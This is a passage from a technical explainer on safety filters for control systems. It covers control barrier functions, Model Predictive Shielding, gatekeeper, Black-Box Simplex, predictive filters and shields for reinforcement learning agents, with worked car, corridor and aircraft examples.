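At (-2, 1), where h = 3, setting α = 1 gives a limit of 1.5 - 1 = 0.5. If the primary controller requests full acceleration, u = 1, the filter cuts it to 0.5. A request for 0.3 or for any braking passes unchanged. At the boundary, h is zero, so the limit is -1 and the filter allows only full braking. When the car is barely moving, dividing by a small x2 makes the limit so large that it has no effect.

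The value of α sets how early the filter intervenes. At the same state, α = 0.5 gives a limit of -0.25, so the car must already brake gently. Any α of 4/3 or more allows full acceleration there and leaves more of the braking for later.

Suppose the filter runs continuously with α = 1 and the primary controller always requests full acceleration. From (-2, 1), the car speeds up slightly, to about 1.07, and then slows down. It never brakes harder than about 0.53 and approaches the wall ever more slowly without reaching it. In the same situation, the Simplex module allowed full acceleration up to speed 1.5 and then braked at full force. Hobbs and colleagues cite such smooth, minimal corrections as one reason runtime assurance has become popular. The corrections are somewhat less smooth and minimal when the filter runs at intervals, because it then needs an extra margin for the time between checks,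 as the Simplex module does.

With several commands, such as steering and acceleration, and a single barrier, the program still has an explicit solution as long as the corrected commands stay within their limits. The condition has the form a·u + b ≥ 0, where a and b depend on the state. If the proposed command violates it, the filter adds the smallest correction along the direction of a that brings a·u + b up to zero. For the car at (-2, 1), a = -2 and b = 1. The proposed command u = 1 gives -2 + 1 = -1, and lowering u by 0.5 raises this to zero.

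Only the sign of h has a fixed meaning, so its size does not measure how safe the system is. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) proves that one can arbitrarily change the value and slope of a valid barrier function at any finite number of interior states and still have a valid barrier for the same set. If researchers train a controller with a reward that rises with h, the reward may therefore favour a state nearer the edge of the set over one farther away.

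### When the command does not appear in dh/dt

The obvious barrier for the car, its distance from the wall h = -x1, fails because its rate of change, dh/dt = -x2, does not contain u. Braking changes the distance only by changing the speed, so at any given instant the inequality either holds or fails whatever the car does. At (-2, 1) with α = 1, it holds for every command, and the filter would permit full acceleration. At (-1, 2), it fails for every command, so the filter has no valid command to select.

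The *relative degree* of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the command appears. For the car, distance has relative degree two, while the stopping-distance function -2·x1 - x2² has relative degree one because it already contains the speed.

A *high-order control barrier function* deals with the delay by adding a second barrier that limits how quickly the first may fall. Start with h0 = -x1 and define

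h1 = dh0/dt + α1·h0 = -x2 - α1·x1.

Keeping h1 at or above zero keeps the speed below α1 times the distance, which in turn keeps h0 from becoming negative. Since h1 contains the speed, its rate of change contains u. Applying the usual condition to h1, with a second constant α2, gives

u ≤ -(α1 + α2)·x2 - α1·α2·x1.

With both constants equal to 1, the limit at (-2, 1) is -2 + 2 = 0, so the car may coast but not accelerate. If the command appears only in a later derivative, the designer adds more functions to the chain in the same way. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) restates the general theorem that a system stays in the set where every function in the chain is non-negative if it starts there.

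The recipe is popular because it turns a simple position constraint into a filter just by differentiating it. But the theorem as stated does not limit the size of the command, and the car's brakes are limited. At (-2, 2) the formula requires u ≤ -2, twice the available braking, although full braking would still stop the car exactly at the wall. At (-3, 3), which also satisfies h0 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ 0, the car needs 4.5 units to stop but has only 3.

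### Finding a barrier function

A good h for the car follows from the physics of braking, but for most machines someone has to search for one. There are three main methods.

*Sum-of-squares programming* searches for a barrier among polynomials. Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but easy if it is written as a sum of squares. For example, x² - 2xy + 2y² equals (x - y)² + y². The method requires the polynomial in each barrier inequality to have this form, which turns the search for coefficients into a convex optimisation problem over a square matrix. The matrix has one row for each possible term of up to half the polynomial's degree. That means 6 rows for degree 4 in two variables, 91 for degree 4 in twelve variables, and 1,820 for degree 8 in twelve. For a fixed degree, the growth is slower than exponential, but it still limits the method to modest systems with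 polynomial dynamics. The search can also fail when a barrier exists, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. Searching for a barrier and a controller at the same time makes the problem non-convex, because unknowns are multiplied together, so engineers usually alternate between the two.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the viability kernel directly. For each state, it finds how close the system will come to breaking the constraint if the best possible controller takes over. For the moving car, this value is the distance left after full braking, -x1 - x2²/2, which is half of h. At (-2, 1) it is 1.5. The method handles nonlinear dynamics, input limits and worst-case disturbances, but it normally runs on a grid of states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Researchers also use it to refine an approximate barrier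 found by another method.

*Neural barrier functions* avoid both the grid and the restriction to polynomials. A training program samples states and penalises the network wherever it violates a barrier condition. Sampling can miss violations, so a verifier must then check the trained network. Many projects use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If the solver finds a state that violates a barrier condition, the training program adds that state to its data and the cycle repeats. The barrier is proved if the solver can show that no such state exists.

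Training a barrier network scales well, so verifying it is the bottleneck. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that SMT-based verification scales poorly to deep networks because its complexity is exponential, and that most of the methods also assume full knowledge of the system. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, notes that a more expressive network can represent a better barrier but is harder to verify. Runtime assurance was meant to avoid the difficulty of verifying neural networks, but a barrier network has to be verified too. The problem is less severe than for the controller, since the barrier network can be smaller and does not change when the controller does.

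The barrier can come from an untrusted source, as long as the check is sound. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose the certificates, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them.

Engineers can also simplify the system before they search for a barrier. In many machines, some parts settle much faster than others. In a robot, for example, the electric current in the motors settles much faster than the movement of the joints. Di Gregorio and colleagues design a barrier for the slow part alone, with a small extra margin in the condition, and prove that the complete machine stays safe if the fast part is fast enough and starts close to its settled value. The faster it settles, the larger the certified set. Other designers avoid searching for a formula by deriving the barrier from a simulated fallback trajectory while the system runs.

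### When no command is allowed

By definition, a valid control barrier function always leaves at least one command that satisfies the barrier condition. The car's stopping-distance function qualifies because full braking gives dh/dt = 0, which satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set. With an unchecked function, the quadratic program may have no solution, and the filter then has no safe command to send. Lin and colleagues warn that using an unverified function in the program can lead to unjustified claims of safety.

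They separate two causes that need different repairs. In *representational* infeasibility, the system can stay in the set, but the designer has chosen a poor h or α. Their example is a single variable x that must stay between -1 and 1. It drifts outwards at the rate x·(1 - x²), and the command can change this rate by at most x/4 in either direction. The drift falls to zero at the edges, so staying inside is easy. But with h = 1 - x² and α = 1/4, no command satisfies the condition when |x| is between about 0.42 and 0.83, because the command cannot slow the drift enough there. Raising α to 1/2 fixes this without changing the set or the command limits.

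Infeasibility is *intrinsic* when the set itself contains states from which the system cannot stay inside, so no choice of h or α helps. Lin and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to stay between two walls, using a high-order barrier based on position alone. When the program had no solution, doubling the constant made it solvable again only briefly, and the vehicle still left the corridor. It also left when it braked at full force from the start. Shrinking the set to the states from which the vehicle can stop in time, using the same kind of stopping-distance function as for the car, fixed the problem.

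To tell the two apart, they propose a measure called the *invariance authority demand*, the fraction of the machine's full command range needed to stay in the set at the worst point on the boundary. A value above 1 means the problem is intrinsic, and is the factor by which the actuators would have to be stronger. For the car's largest safe set the demand is exactly 1, since staying inside requires full braking at the boundary. For the smaller set of the fallback that brakes at half strength, it is 0.5. For the constraint set x1 ≤ 0 it is infinite, because no braking, however strong, can change the car's speed instantly when it touches the wall. Computing the measure for a complicated machine may be as hard as verifying the barrier function.

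Constraints can also conflict even when each can be satisfied alone. For example, one may require a command of at least 1 while another requires at most 0. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly when this happens for linear systems with linear constraints. It groups constraints that limit the same combination of commands. Each group then reduces to a lower and an upper bound on one number, and a solution exists if the actuators can reach values within the bounds.

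Their example has the same dynamics as the car, but with five constraints on position and speed and commands between -2 and 2. At position 2 and velocity -2.8, one constraint requires a command of at least 2.6, which is above the limit. The system can still recover from this state, because holding a command of 2 until it stops would keep all five constraints satisfied. But the set the filter was designed for also contains the state (2.5, -3.5), where even a command of 2 cannot prevent a violation. Mousavi and colleagues therefore halved the inner constants (the α1 of the high-order recipe) for the two position constraints, which removes both states from the set. They then proved that the program always has a solution in the smaller set if the remaining constants are at least 7/19, or about 0.37, and chose 0.4. Their method also identifies conflicts that no value of the remaining constants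 can resolve, so designers can tell when they need to change the set instead of tuning further.

A simulated aircraft had limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load, which gave six constraints on two commands. The constraints fell into two groups, so the filter needed only two clipping operations and no solver. It kept the peak load to 0.00771 g, under the limit of 0.008 g, while a filter that ignored this limit let the load reach 0.00975 g. The proof applies to a linear model with a filter that acts continuously. The simulated aircraft was nonlinear and its filter ran every hundredth of a second, so this result is evidence from a test and not part of the guarantee.

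For nonlinear systems, a filter can at least monitor how close it is to having no available command that satisfies every constraint. *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines a margin for this. A command's score is its smallest surplus over all the constraints, where a violation counts as a negative surplus, and the margin is the highest score among the available commands. Some available command satisfies every constraint exactly when the margin is zero or more. At the state (2, -2.8) above, the margin is -0.6.

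Adding goals to the program makes conflicts more likely. Some designers add a second inequality, based on a Lyapunov function, that forces the system towards a target. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) does this and states that the program may have no solution, so its theorem assumes that one exists. Even without limits on the commands, the two inequalities can require opposite changes in the same command. Deadlines have a similar effect. *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (2026) shrinks the safe set over time so that the system must reach a smaller region by a fixed moment. If the set shrinks too fast for the actuators, no permitted command remains.

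### Effects on the rest of the behaviour

The filter minimises its correction at each instant without accounting for later effects, so a system can remain safe and still behave badly.

One common result is an unwanted resting point. Suppose a robot that can set its velocity directly is heading for a target on the far side of a round pillar. When it reaches the pillar, the filter blocks any velocity towards the pillar. If the target is exactly behind the pillar, the proposed command points straight at the pillar, the nearest permitted command is zero, and the robot stops. In this simple case, a small sideways push is enough for the robot to slide round. Mestres and colleagues cite earlier work in which the extra resting points are stable, so the system settles there instead of at its target.

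When the filter is active on a linear system with one linear constraint, the system follows a different linear equation from the one its designer intended. An eigenvalue of that equation is a rate at which part of the motion grows or, if negative, dies away. If no eigenvalue is zero, the target is the only resting point exactly when the number of positive real eigenvalues is even. If at least one eigenvalue is real and positive, some trajectories grow without limit while staying inside the safe set.

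Suppose a constraint on the car requires its speed x2 to be at least x1 - 1, and the target is to rest at x1 = 0. Under the filter, the car can also come to rest at x1 = 1, exactly on the boundary. At any position beyond 1, the constraint requires a positive speed, which increases x1 and so raises the required speed. The car then keeps moving away from the target, even though the filter satisfies the constraint. For systems with a single command, Mestres and colleagues show that neither α nor the primary controller's gains affect the result of the test. In such cases the designer has to change the constraint.

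The system can also become unstable if the filter repeatedly turns on and off. The quadratic program's command normally varies continuously with the state, so it does not chatter like a crude switch. But *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems* (Lawan, Carrasco and Su, 2026) examines a known example in which two masses joined by a spring become unstable under a filter. The system is stable when the filter is always inactive or always active, but it diverges when it keeps alternating between the two, because each change adds to the oscillation.

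A study of flight-envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft or missile within its aerodynamic and structural limits, calculated how much robustness a controller loses while a barrier-function filter is active (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026, *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection*). The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the control loop can be wrong before the system becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the delay it can tolerate, expressed as an angle within one cycle of oscillation. In a two-variable example, the original controller had a gain margin of 8.14 decibels (a factor of about 2.5) and a phase margin of 47.2 degrees (about an eighth of a cycle), and both fell to zero while the filter was active.

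Zero margins are a natural consequence of holding a system at a rate limit. The filter limited x2, the rate at which x1 changes. At the limit it controls only x2, so nothing corrects an error in x1 until the filter stops intervening. The margins were calculated for the moments when the filter is active, in an illustration simpler than the missile model in the same paper, and every simulated trajectory still reached its target. The result still matters for certified aircraft, because engineers have to demonstrate these margins and can't rely on them during manoeuvres in which the filter intervenes.

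Autenrieb and colleagues' remedy is to filter the reference instead of the command. The reference is the flight controller's target value, such as a requested angle of attack. Their filter uses a combined model of the vehicle and controller to find the closest reference that keeps the vehicle within its limits, and the controller then tracks that reference as usual. The controller for their missile model had margins of at least 16 decibels and 70 degrees. They acknowledge that the filter still affects stability, because it makes the reference depend on the state, but they derive a bound on how strongly the filter may react. A large α makes the filter less restrictive far from the limits and more abrupt near them, so designers have to choose α for both stability and safety.

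Other remedies redesign the primary controller. Mestres and colleagues give a pair of matrix inequalities whose solution is a controller that brings the system to its target from every starting state, whether or not the filter is active. The controller works because a single Lyapunov function falls in both modes, so it keeps falling as the system switches between them. For constraints whose relative degree equals the number of state variables, Lawan and colleagues give a simpler test for whether such a function exists. They also derive a controller for these systems that never triggers the filter, but it can be aggressive. With four state variables, doubling all the barrier's constants eventually multiplies the controller's gains by about 16.

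All of these remedies assume a controller with known linear equations, which a neural network does not have. The safety proof holds for any primary controller, but the stability results do not. Filtering the reference partly avoids this problem, because a network can choose the references while a conventional controller tracks them. The stability analysis then covers the conventional controller and the filter, and the network affects only the references.

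## How can a fallback be checked while the system is running?

Engineers usually cannot work out a useful safe set in advance for a machine with dozens of interacting variables, or one whose surroundings keep changing. But a computer can often simulate the fallback from the machine's current state and check that it works. Hobbs and colleagues recommend this approach for complex systems, and Auto GCAS on the F-16 uses it.

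### The implicit safe set

The method starts from a *terminal set*, a small set of safe states in which a simple controller can keep the machine forever. Engineers can often identify one from general knowledge of the machine, such as a car standing still, an aeroplane flying a loiter circle, or a spacecraft staying in a safe orbit. The *implicit safe set* contains every state from which the fallback reaches the terminal set within a fixed time while staying inside the constraint set. Engineers don't need an explicit description of this set, because they can test any single state by simulating the fallback from it. The simulation can be short because the simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely once it reaches the terminal set.

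In the example of the car and the wall, the terminal set consists of the states in which the car is stopped anywhere up to the wall, and the fallback is full braking. A long enough simulation of the fallback accepts the same states as the formula for h(x), without using that formula.

The time limit can make the set smaller than it needs to be. A simulation that covers one unit of time rejects a car moving at speed 1.5 even if the wall is 100 units away, because the car has not stopped when the simulation ends. Designers can simulate for longer, or compute a larger terminal set beforehand so that the fallback reaches it sooner.

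*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is unsafe to simulate the primary controller and switch to the fallback only when the simulation predicts a violation. Under this popular rule, the fallback may take over too late. Suppose the car is 1.375 units from the wall at speed 1.5, and the filter simulates half a unit of time ahead. Full acceleration would bring the car to 0.5 units from the wall at speed 2. The simulation shows no crash, so the filter allows the command. At the next check the simulation predicts a crash, but by then the car needs two units of distance to stop.

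### Model Predictive Shielding

*Model Predictive Shielding* simulates both controllers, one after the other. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives the following cycle:

1. Simulate one step of the primary controller's command.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the fallback for up to N steps.
3. If the fallback reaches the terminal set without leaving the constraint set, execute the primary controller's command. Otherwise, execute the fallback's.

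In the car example, the simulated fallback fails when it starts 0.5 units from the wall at speed 2, so the filter brakes one step earlier and the car stops 0.25 units from the wall. The fallback is sure to work from that earlier state because the previous check simulated it from there.

Bastani divides the fallback into a recovery controller, which brings the machine to a resting point, and an equilibrium controller, which keeps it there. Only the equilibrium controller needs a proof. For a walking robot, the recovery controller could be a neural network trained to bring a running robot to a standstill. A poorly trained recovery controller would fail more checks and slow the robot down, but it would not make the robot less safe. Because some resting points, such as standing upright, are unstable, Bastani also computes a region around them from which the equilibrium controller provably keeps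 the robot safe.

The computing time grows in proportion to N. If a check runs out of time, the filter can safely treat it as failed. The proof assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic and that the robot perceives obstacles accurately.

### gatekeeper

Model Predictive Shielding checks only whether the fallback could safely take over at the end of the next step, which can be needlessly strict. Suppose a car is approaching a railway crossing at speed 1, and no train is due for a long time. The tracks lie between positions 0 and 1, the car is at -0.5, and it needs a distance of 0.5 to stop. The fallback is full braking, and the terminal set consists of states where the car is standing still clear of the tracks. If the car drives on for one time step of 0.1 and then brakes, it stops on the tracks, so the check fails. The car therefore brakes immediately, stops at the edge of the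 tracks and never crosses, even though it could stop safely on the other side if it drove on for slightly more than one unit of time before braking.

The *gatekeeper* algorithm searches for such later switching times. In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) start with a trajectory from the machine's planner, which acts as the primary controller. The software builds candidates that follow this trajectory up to some switching time and then follow the fallback into the terminal set. A candidate is valid if it stays in the constraint set until it reaches the terminal set. The simplest version commits the machine to the valid candidate with the latest switching time. If no new candidate is valid, the machine continues along the last committed trajectory. When a drone explores unknown surroundings, as in *Enabling Safety for Aerial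 Robots* (2025), candidates must stay within the space the drone currently perceives as safe.

The search is fast because it varies only one number, the switching time. The committed trajectory departs from the plan only after the switch, so it falls short of the best safe trajectory by at most the performance lost through that departure. The software can compute this bound while the machine runs. In a formation-flight problem with several zones to avoid, Agrawal and Panagou found near-optimal trajectories in about 1% of the time a standard solver needed.

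However, unlike Model Predictive Shielding, gatekeeper guarantees safety only if the machine carries out the primary controller's planned commands. Once the car is on the tracks, for example, braking immediately is no longer safe, and the car has to finish the planned crossing first. Agrawal and Panagou use a separate controller to track the committed trajectory. If the primary controller is a neural network whose later commands might differ from the simulated ones, the software would have to store the simulated commands and use those.

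### Backup control barrier functions

A filter that uses a *backup control barrier function* adjusts the command instead of switching controllers. The function's value is the smallest safety margin along the fallback's simulated path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the terminal set. The filter solves the usual quadratic program to find the command closest to the proposed one that meets the barrier condition. In practice, it applies this condition at a finite number of points on the path, using a calculation of how the present command would change the margin at each point.

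For the car, this gives the same limit on acceleration as the barrier function that engineers derived by hand.

This method largely avoids programs with no solution. Executing the fallback's command leaves the predicted path unchanged, so that command always satisfies the conditions along the path. The designer only has to ensure that it also satisfies the conditions for the terminal set, which is small and easier to analyse.

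The choice of fallback still limits where the machine can go. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) simulates a quadrotor landing between walls, with a hovering point as its refuge. The quadrotor flew much closer to the landing point when separate controllers were used to enlarge the safe set and to hold it at its refuge. It reached the landing point when the method also adapted the controller's gains during the descent.

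### Needless interventions

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods by the states in which each leaves the primary controller's command unchanged. Model Predictive Shielding is a special case of gatekeeper because it tests only one of the switching times that gatekeeper searches. With the same fallback and time limits, gatekeeper therefore accepts every command that Model Predictive Shielding accepts, and sometimes more.

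If a backup barrier function filter is inactive at a state and at all nearby states in the implicit safe set, gatekeeper also accepts the primary controller's command. This is because the primary controller can run for a short time without leaving that set, so switching to the fallback at the end of that time is valid. This argument can fail at the edge of the region where the filter is inactive.

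All three methods are conservative because they judge safety by whether the fallback could take over, which Kim and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup". They intervene if it could not, even when the primary controller would have stayed safe by itself.

Kim and colleagues show the effect in two simulations. In the first, a robot must get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed, and the fallback is to hide in a side pocket. In the second, a car drives along a clear motorway lane with another vehicle in the next lane and an empty lane beyond it, and the fallback is to move to the empty lane. The results are averages over five trials.

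| Filter | Hallway: time under primary controller | Reached goal | Computing time | Motorway: time under primary controller | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms | 100% | 3.6 ms |

In the hallway, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot went there once and left as soon as it found a later switching time that worked. On the motorway, the first two filters made the car change lanes unnecessarily.

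These scenarios suit gatekeeper because the fallback becomes available later in both, but gatekeeper can use it only if that happens within its search horizon. With a horizon shorter than one time unit, gatekeeper would find no valid switch at the railway crossing and would stop the car, as Model Predictive Shielding does. A poor fallback also restricts all three methods.

Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the switching rule, modifying the rewards to enforce safety. In most of their scenarios, this let the primary controller act significantly more often than existing methods did. But the rule is trained for a particular primary controller, so engineers would probably have to retrain it when that controller changes.

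### Black-Box Simplex

The methods above assume that the fallback is a fixed rule that behaves in use as it did in simulation. Some of the best candidates do not meet this assumption. An optimiser, for example, may find a good plan at one step and none at the next. Black-Box Simplex, by Mehmood and colleagues, allows such a fallback by storing its last checked plan.

At each step, the primary controller proposes a command, and the fallback extends it into a sequence of commands. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that the system stays in the constraint set throughout the sequence and would stay there forever if the last command were repeated. An accepted sequence replaces the stored one. If the module rejects the new sequence or runs out of time, it keeps the stored one. The system then executes the first command of the stored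 sequence, and the module removes that command from the store.

After the first command of a permanently safe plan is executed, the rest of the plan is also permanently safe. The decision module replaces the stored plan only with another permanently safe plan, so a system that starts with one always has one stored. Miller and colleagues list the method as safe only if the fallback can recover from every safe state, but the proof seems to require just a permanently safe plan at the start and a correct decision module.

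A module that rejected everything would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about performance. The primary controller keeps full control if it proposes only commands from which recovery is possible, the fallback finds a permanently safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every such plan.

The first test used simulated robots that start on a circle and have to swap sides. Both controllers were optimisers that were deliberately made unreliable by cutting their computation short. With 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans, and all the robots reached their targets. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7.

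This study's test for permanent safety has a small gap. It requires only that the robots' straight-line paths do not cross after the plan ends, so a fast robot could still break the distance limit by overtaking a slow one on a parallel path half a unit away. Requiring every pair of robots to be moving apart would close the gap.

The second study does use a test of that kind, on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The primary controller flies each aircraft straight across, which would cause a collision in the middle. The fallback uses neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks were designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The study compares Black-Box Simplex with using the networks alone.

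With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft come as close as 1,600 feet, compared with 5,342 for the networks alone, so they made much smaller detours under Black-Box Simplex. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Under Black-Box Simplex, the 15 aircraft circled the centre as if it were a roundabout, although nobody had programmed this.

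### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* searches for a new safe plan at every step instead of relying on a fixed fallback. It comes from model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly optimises a plan for the next few moments and executes only the first command. The filter looks for a sequence of commands that keeps the system in the constraint set and brings it into the terminal set by the end, with the first command as close as possible to the one the learned controller proposed. If the proposed command can begin such a sequence, the filter leaves it unchanged.

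If a solution exists at one step, another is guaranteed to exist at the next. This property is called *recursive feasibility*. The filter can construct the new solution by taking the old plan, dropping the command it has just executed, and adding a command at the end that keeps the system in the terminal set.

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues tested the method on a miniature race car in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021). The filter ran 80 times a second and planned 60 steps (three-quarters of a second) ahead. Its terminal set was a region around steady driving along the centre line. The car stayed on the track even when a human driver deliberately steered towards the wall. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate an expert controller while it drove the real car. The filter often intervened in the first round of training, but hardly at all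 by the fifth.

The experiment did not meet all the conditions of the proof. The optimiser could violate the track limits and the terminal condition at a penalty, so that it always had a solution. The proof for the terminal set also covers only stretches of constant curvature, not the changes between them. The test results are therefore good evidence, but they do not demonstrate the full guarantee.

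Optimisers can also struggle when there are separate ways round an obstacle. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) generate hundreds of random plans instead. If any of them is safe, the filter allows the proposed command and stores the safest plan. Otherwise, it continues with the stored plan. In one test, a robot got stuck when the samples clustered around a single route, but reached its goal when they were spread over several.

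With 757 samples, the filter almost never intervenes when more than 10% of the plans it could draw are safe. This bound limits needless interventions, while safety comes from the stored plan. The bound also depends on how the filter draws its samples, so a poor sampling method could miss safe plans and still satisfy it. In 100 simulated cases with five vehicles at a junction, the filter reduced the cases with a collision from 15 to zero. It intervened in 38 cases, so at least 23 would have ended without a collision anyway.

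### Computing time and prediction error

All these methods need to finish their calculations before the next decision. The three filters in Kim and colleagues' comparison easily met this deadline, which was 100 milliseconds for the hallway robot and 50 for the car. Testing gatekeeper's switching times in parallel reduced its average calculation time in the hallway from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds.

Larger systems are harder to check in real time. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, but simulating 15 aircraft one after another reduced the speed to less than four times real time. Because the module made a decision every two seconds, it could check only about seven seconds of flight before each decision. Checking longer plans would require parallel computing or faster code.

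The simulation also has to be accurate. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated path gets longer. To deal with this, the software can check every state the system might reach, as a Simplex decision module can for a single period. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the path could leave the constraint set between the points the software checks. Smaller time steps or an added margin can deal with this.

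Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots, with either errors in the measured positions and speeds or small disturbances at every step. It took only about two milliseconds because the robots have simple linear dynamics. The reachable set grows along the plan because a stored list of commands, unlike a feedback controller, does not correct for errors. The F-16 tests assumed an exact model, and with 15 aircraft the closest pair had a margin of only half a foot. The 15-aircraft system has 240 variables and nonlinear dynamics, and the researchers doubt that an existing tool could compute its reachable sets.

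## How does a shield filter the actions of a learning agent?

When a system has a finite number of states and actions, a computer can check all of them before the system runs, along with everything the environment might do, and work out which actions are safe in each state. A *shield* is a safety filter that restricts the learning agent, which is the primary controller, to those safe actions.

### From circuits to learning agents

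Shields began as a way to correct hardware. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small circuit to a chip design that is too complex to verify. The circuit reads the design's inputs and outputs, and changes an output only if that output would break one of a few critical rules.

Their main example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green lights. Both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A real controller might also respond to pedestrians, the weather and neighbouring lights, but the shield needs only these three rules. The researchers' software generated the shield in a fraction of a second, as a circuit with 41 logic gates and 5 bits of memory.

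A shield should have two properties. *Correctness* means that the design and shield together always obey the rules. *Minimum interference* means that the shield changes outputs only when necessary and as little as possible. A shield that kept both traffic lights at an intersection red forever would be correct but would interfere far too much.

This first kind of shield was built on the assumption that errors are rare. After an error, it could deviate from the design for at most k steps. If a second error occurred during those steps, the shield still enforced the rules but no longer minimised its changes. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) describes how other researchers criticised this weakness and built a shield that handles bursts of errors by minimising its deviation separately at every step.

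Learning agents make many errors in quick succession, at least early in training. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions in an environment, which returns a new state and a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward over time. Without a shield, the agent may discover that an action is disastrous only by taking it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning so that the agent obeys the safety rules during and after training.

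### Building a shield

The construction has five steps:

1. Write the safety specification in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. Any violation must show up after a finite number of steps.
2. Translate the specification into an automaton, a set of states linked by arrows. It moves from state to state as the system runs, and enters an error state if the system breaks a rule.
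3. Combine the automaton with a model of the environment that lists the possible results of each action. The model needs no probabilities and can leave out details that do not affect safety, but it must include everything the real environment can do.
4. Treat the combination as a game between two players. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses among their possible results, and the agent loses if the automaton enters its error state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.
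5. Allow an action only if all its possible results lie in the winning region.

The winning region is the discrete counterpart of the viability kernel. Treating the environment as an opponent makes the guarantee hold for everything the environment might do, even though it is not really hostile.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between one and two litres flow in every second, and up to one litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so the automaton has to track how recently the valve moved. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to six litres could flow in before the agent may close it again.

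### A corridor with five states

A smaller game is simple enough to solve by hand. A robot works in a corridor of four cells that ends at a staircase, and its only rule is never to fall down the stairs. Cells 1 and 2 are dry, but cells 3 and 4 are wet, and a robot that tries to back away in a wet cell may slide forward instead.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | stay | 1 |
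| Cell 1 | forward | 2 |
| Cell 2 | stay | 2 |
| Cell 2 | back | 1 |
| Cell 2 | forward | 3 |
| Cell 3 | back | 2 or 4 |
| Cell 3 | forward | 4 |
| Cell 4 | back | 3 or stairs |
| Cell 4 | forward | stairs |

To find the winning region, we start with all four cells and repeatedly remove any cell where every action could lead out of the remaining set. In the first round we remove cell 4, because both of its actions could end on the stairs. In the second round we remove cell 3, because both of its actions could lead to cell 4. A third round removes nothing, because the robot can stay in either cell 1 or cell 2, so those two cells are the winning region.

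In the winning region, the shield blocks only the move forward from cell 2. After that move, the robot can usually back out again, but it could slide twice in a row and reach the stairs, whatever it did in cell 3 or cell 4. A filter that checked only whether the next state was the staircase would allow the move, because it leads to a cell that is still two moves from the stairs.

### Why blocking single actions makes the whole run safe

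The shield checks one action at a time, but its guarantee covers the whole run, by the same induction as for any safety filter. Every state in the winning region has at least one action whose possible results all lie in the region, because we removed any state without one. The shield allows only such actions, so a run that starts in the region stays in it.

The shield also never blocks an agent that is already safe, because it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a state outside the winning region. We removed each such state in some round n because every action there could lead to a bad state or to a state removed in an earlier round. So whatever the agent does next, the environment can push it into states removed in earlier and earlier rounds, until it reaches a bad state within n steps. An agent that would take a blocked action is therefore not safe. In the corridor, we removed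 cell 3 in round two, and two slides take the robot from there to the stairs.

Both results depend on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a blocked action would be dangerous in at least one environment that fits the model, but the real environment may be a different one. A coarse model may include outcomes that never happen, and the shield will then block some harmless actions. If the model leaves out an outcome that does happen, the safety guarantee fails.

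### Offering a list or correcting a choice

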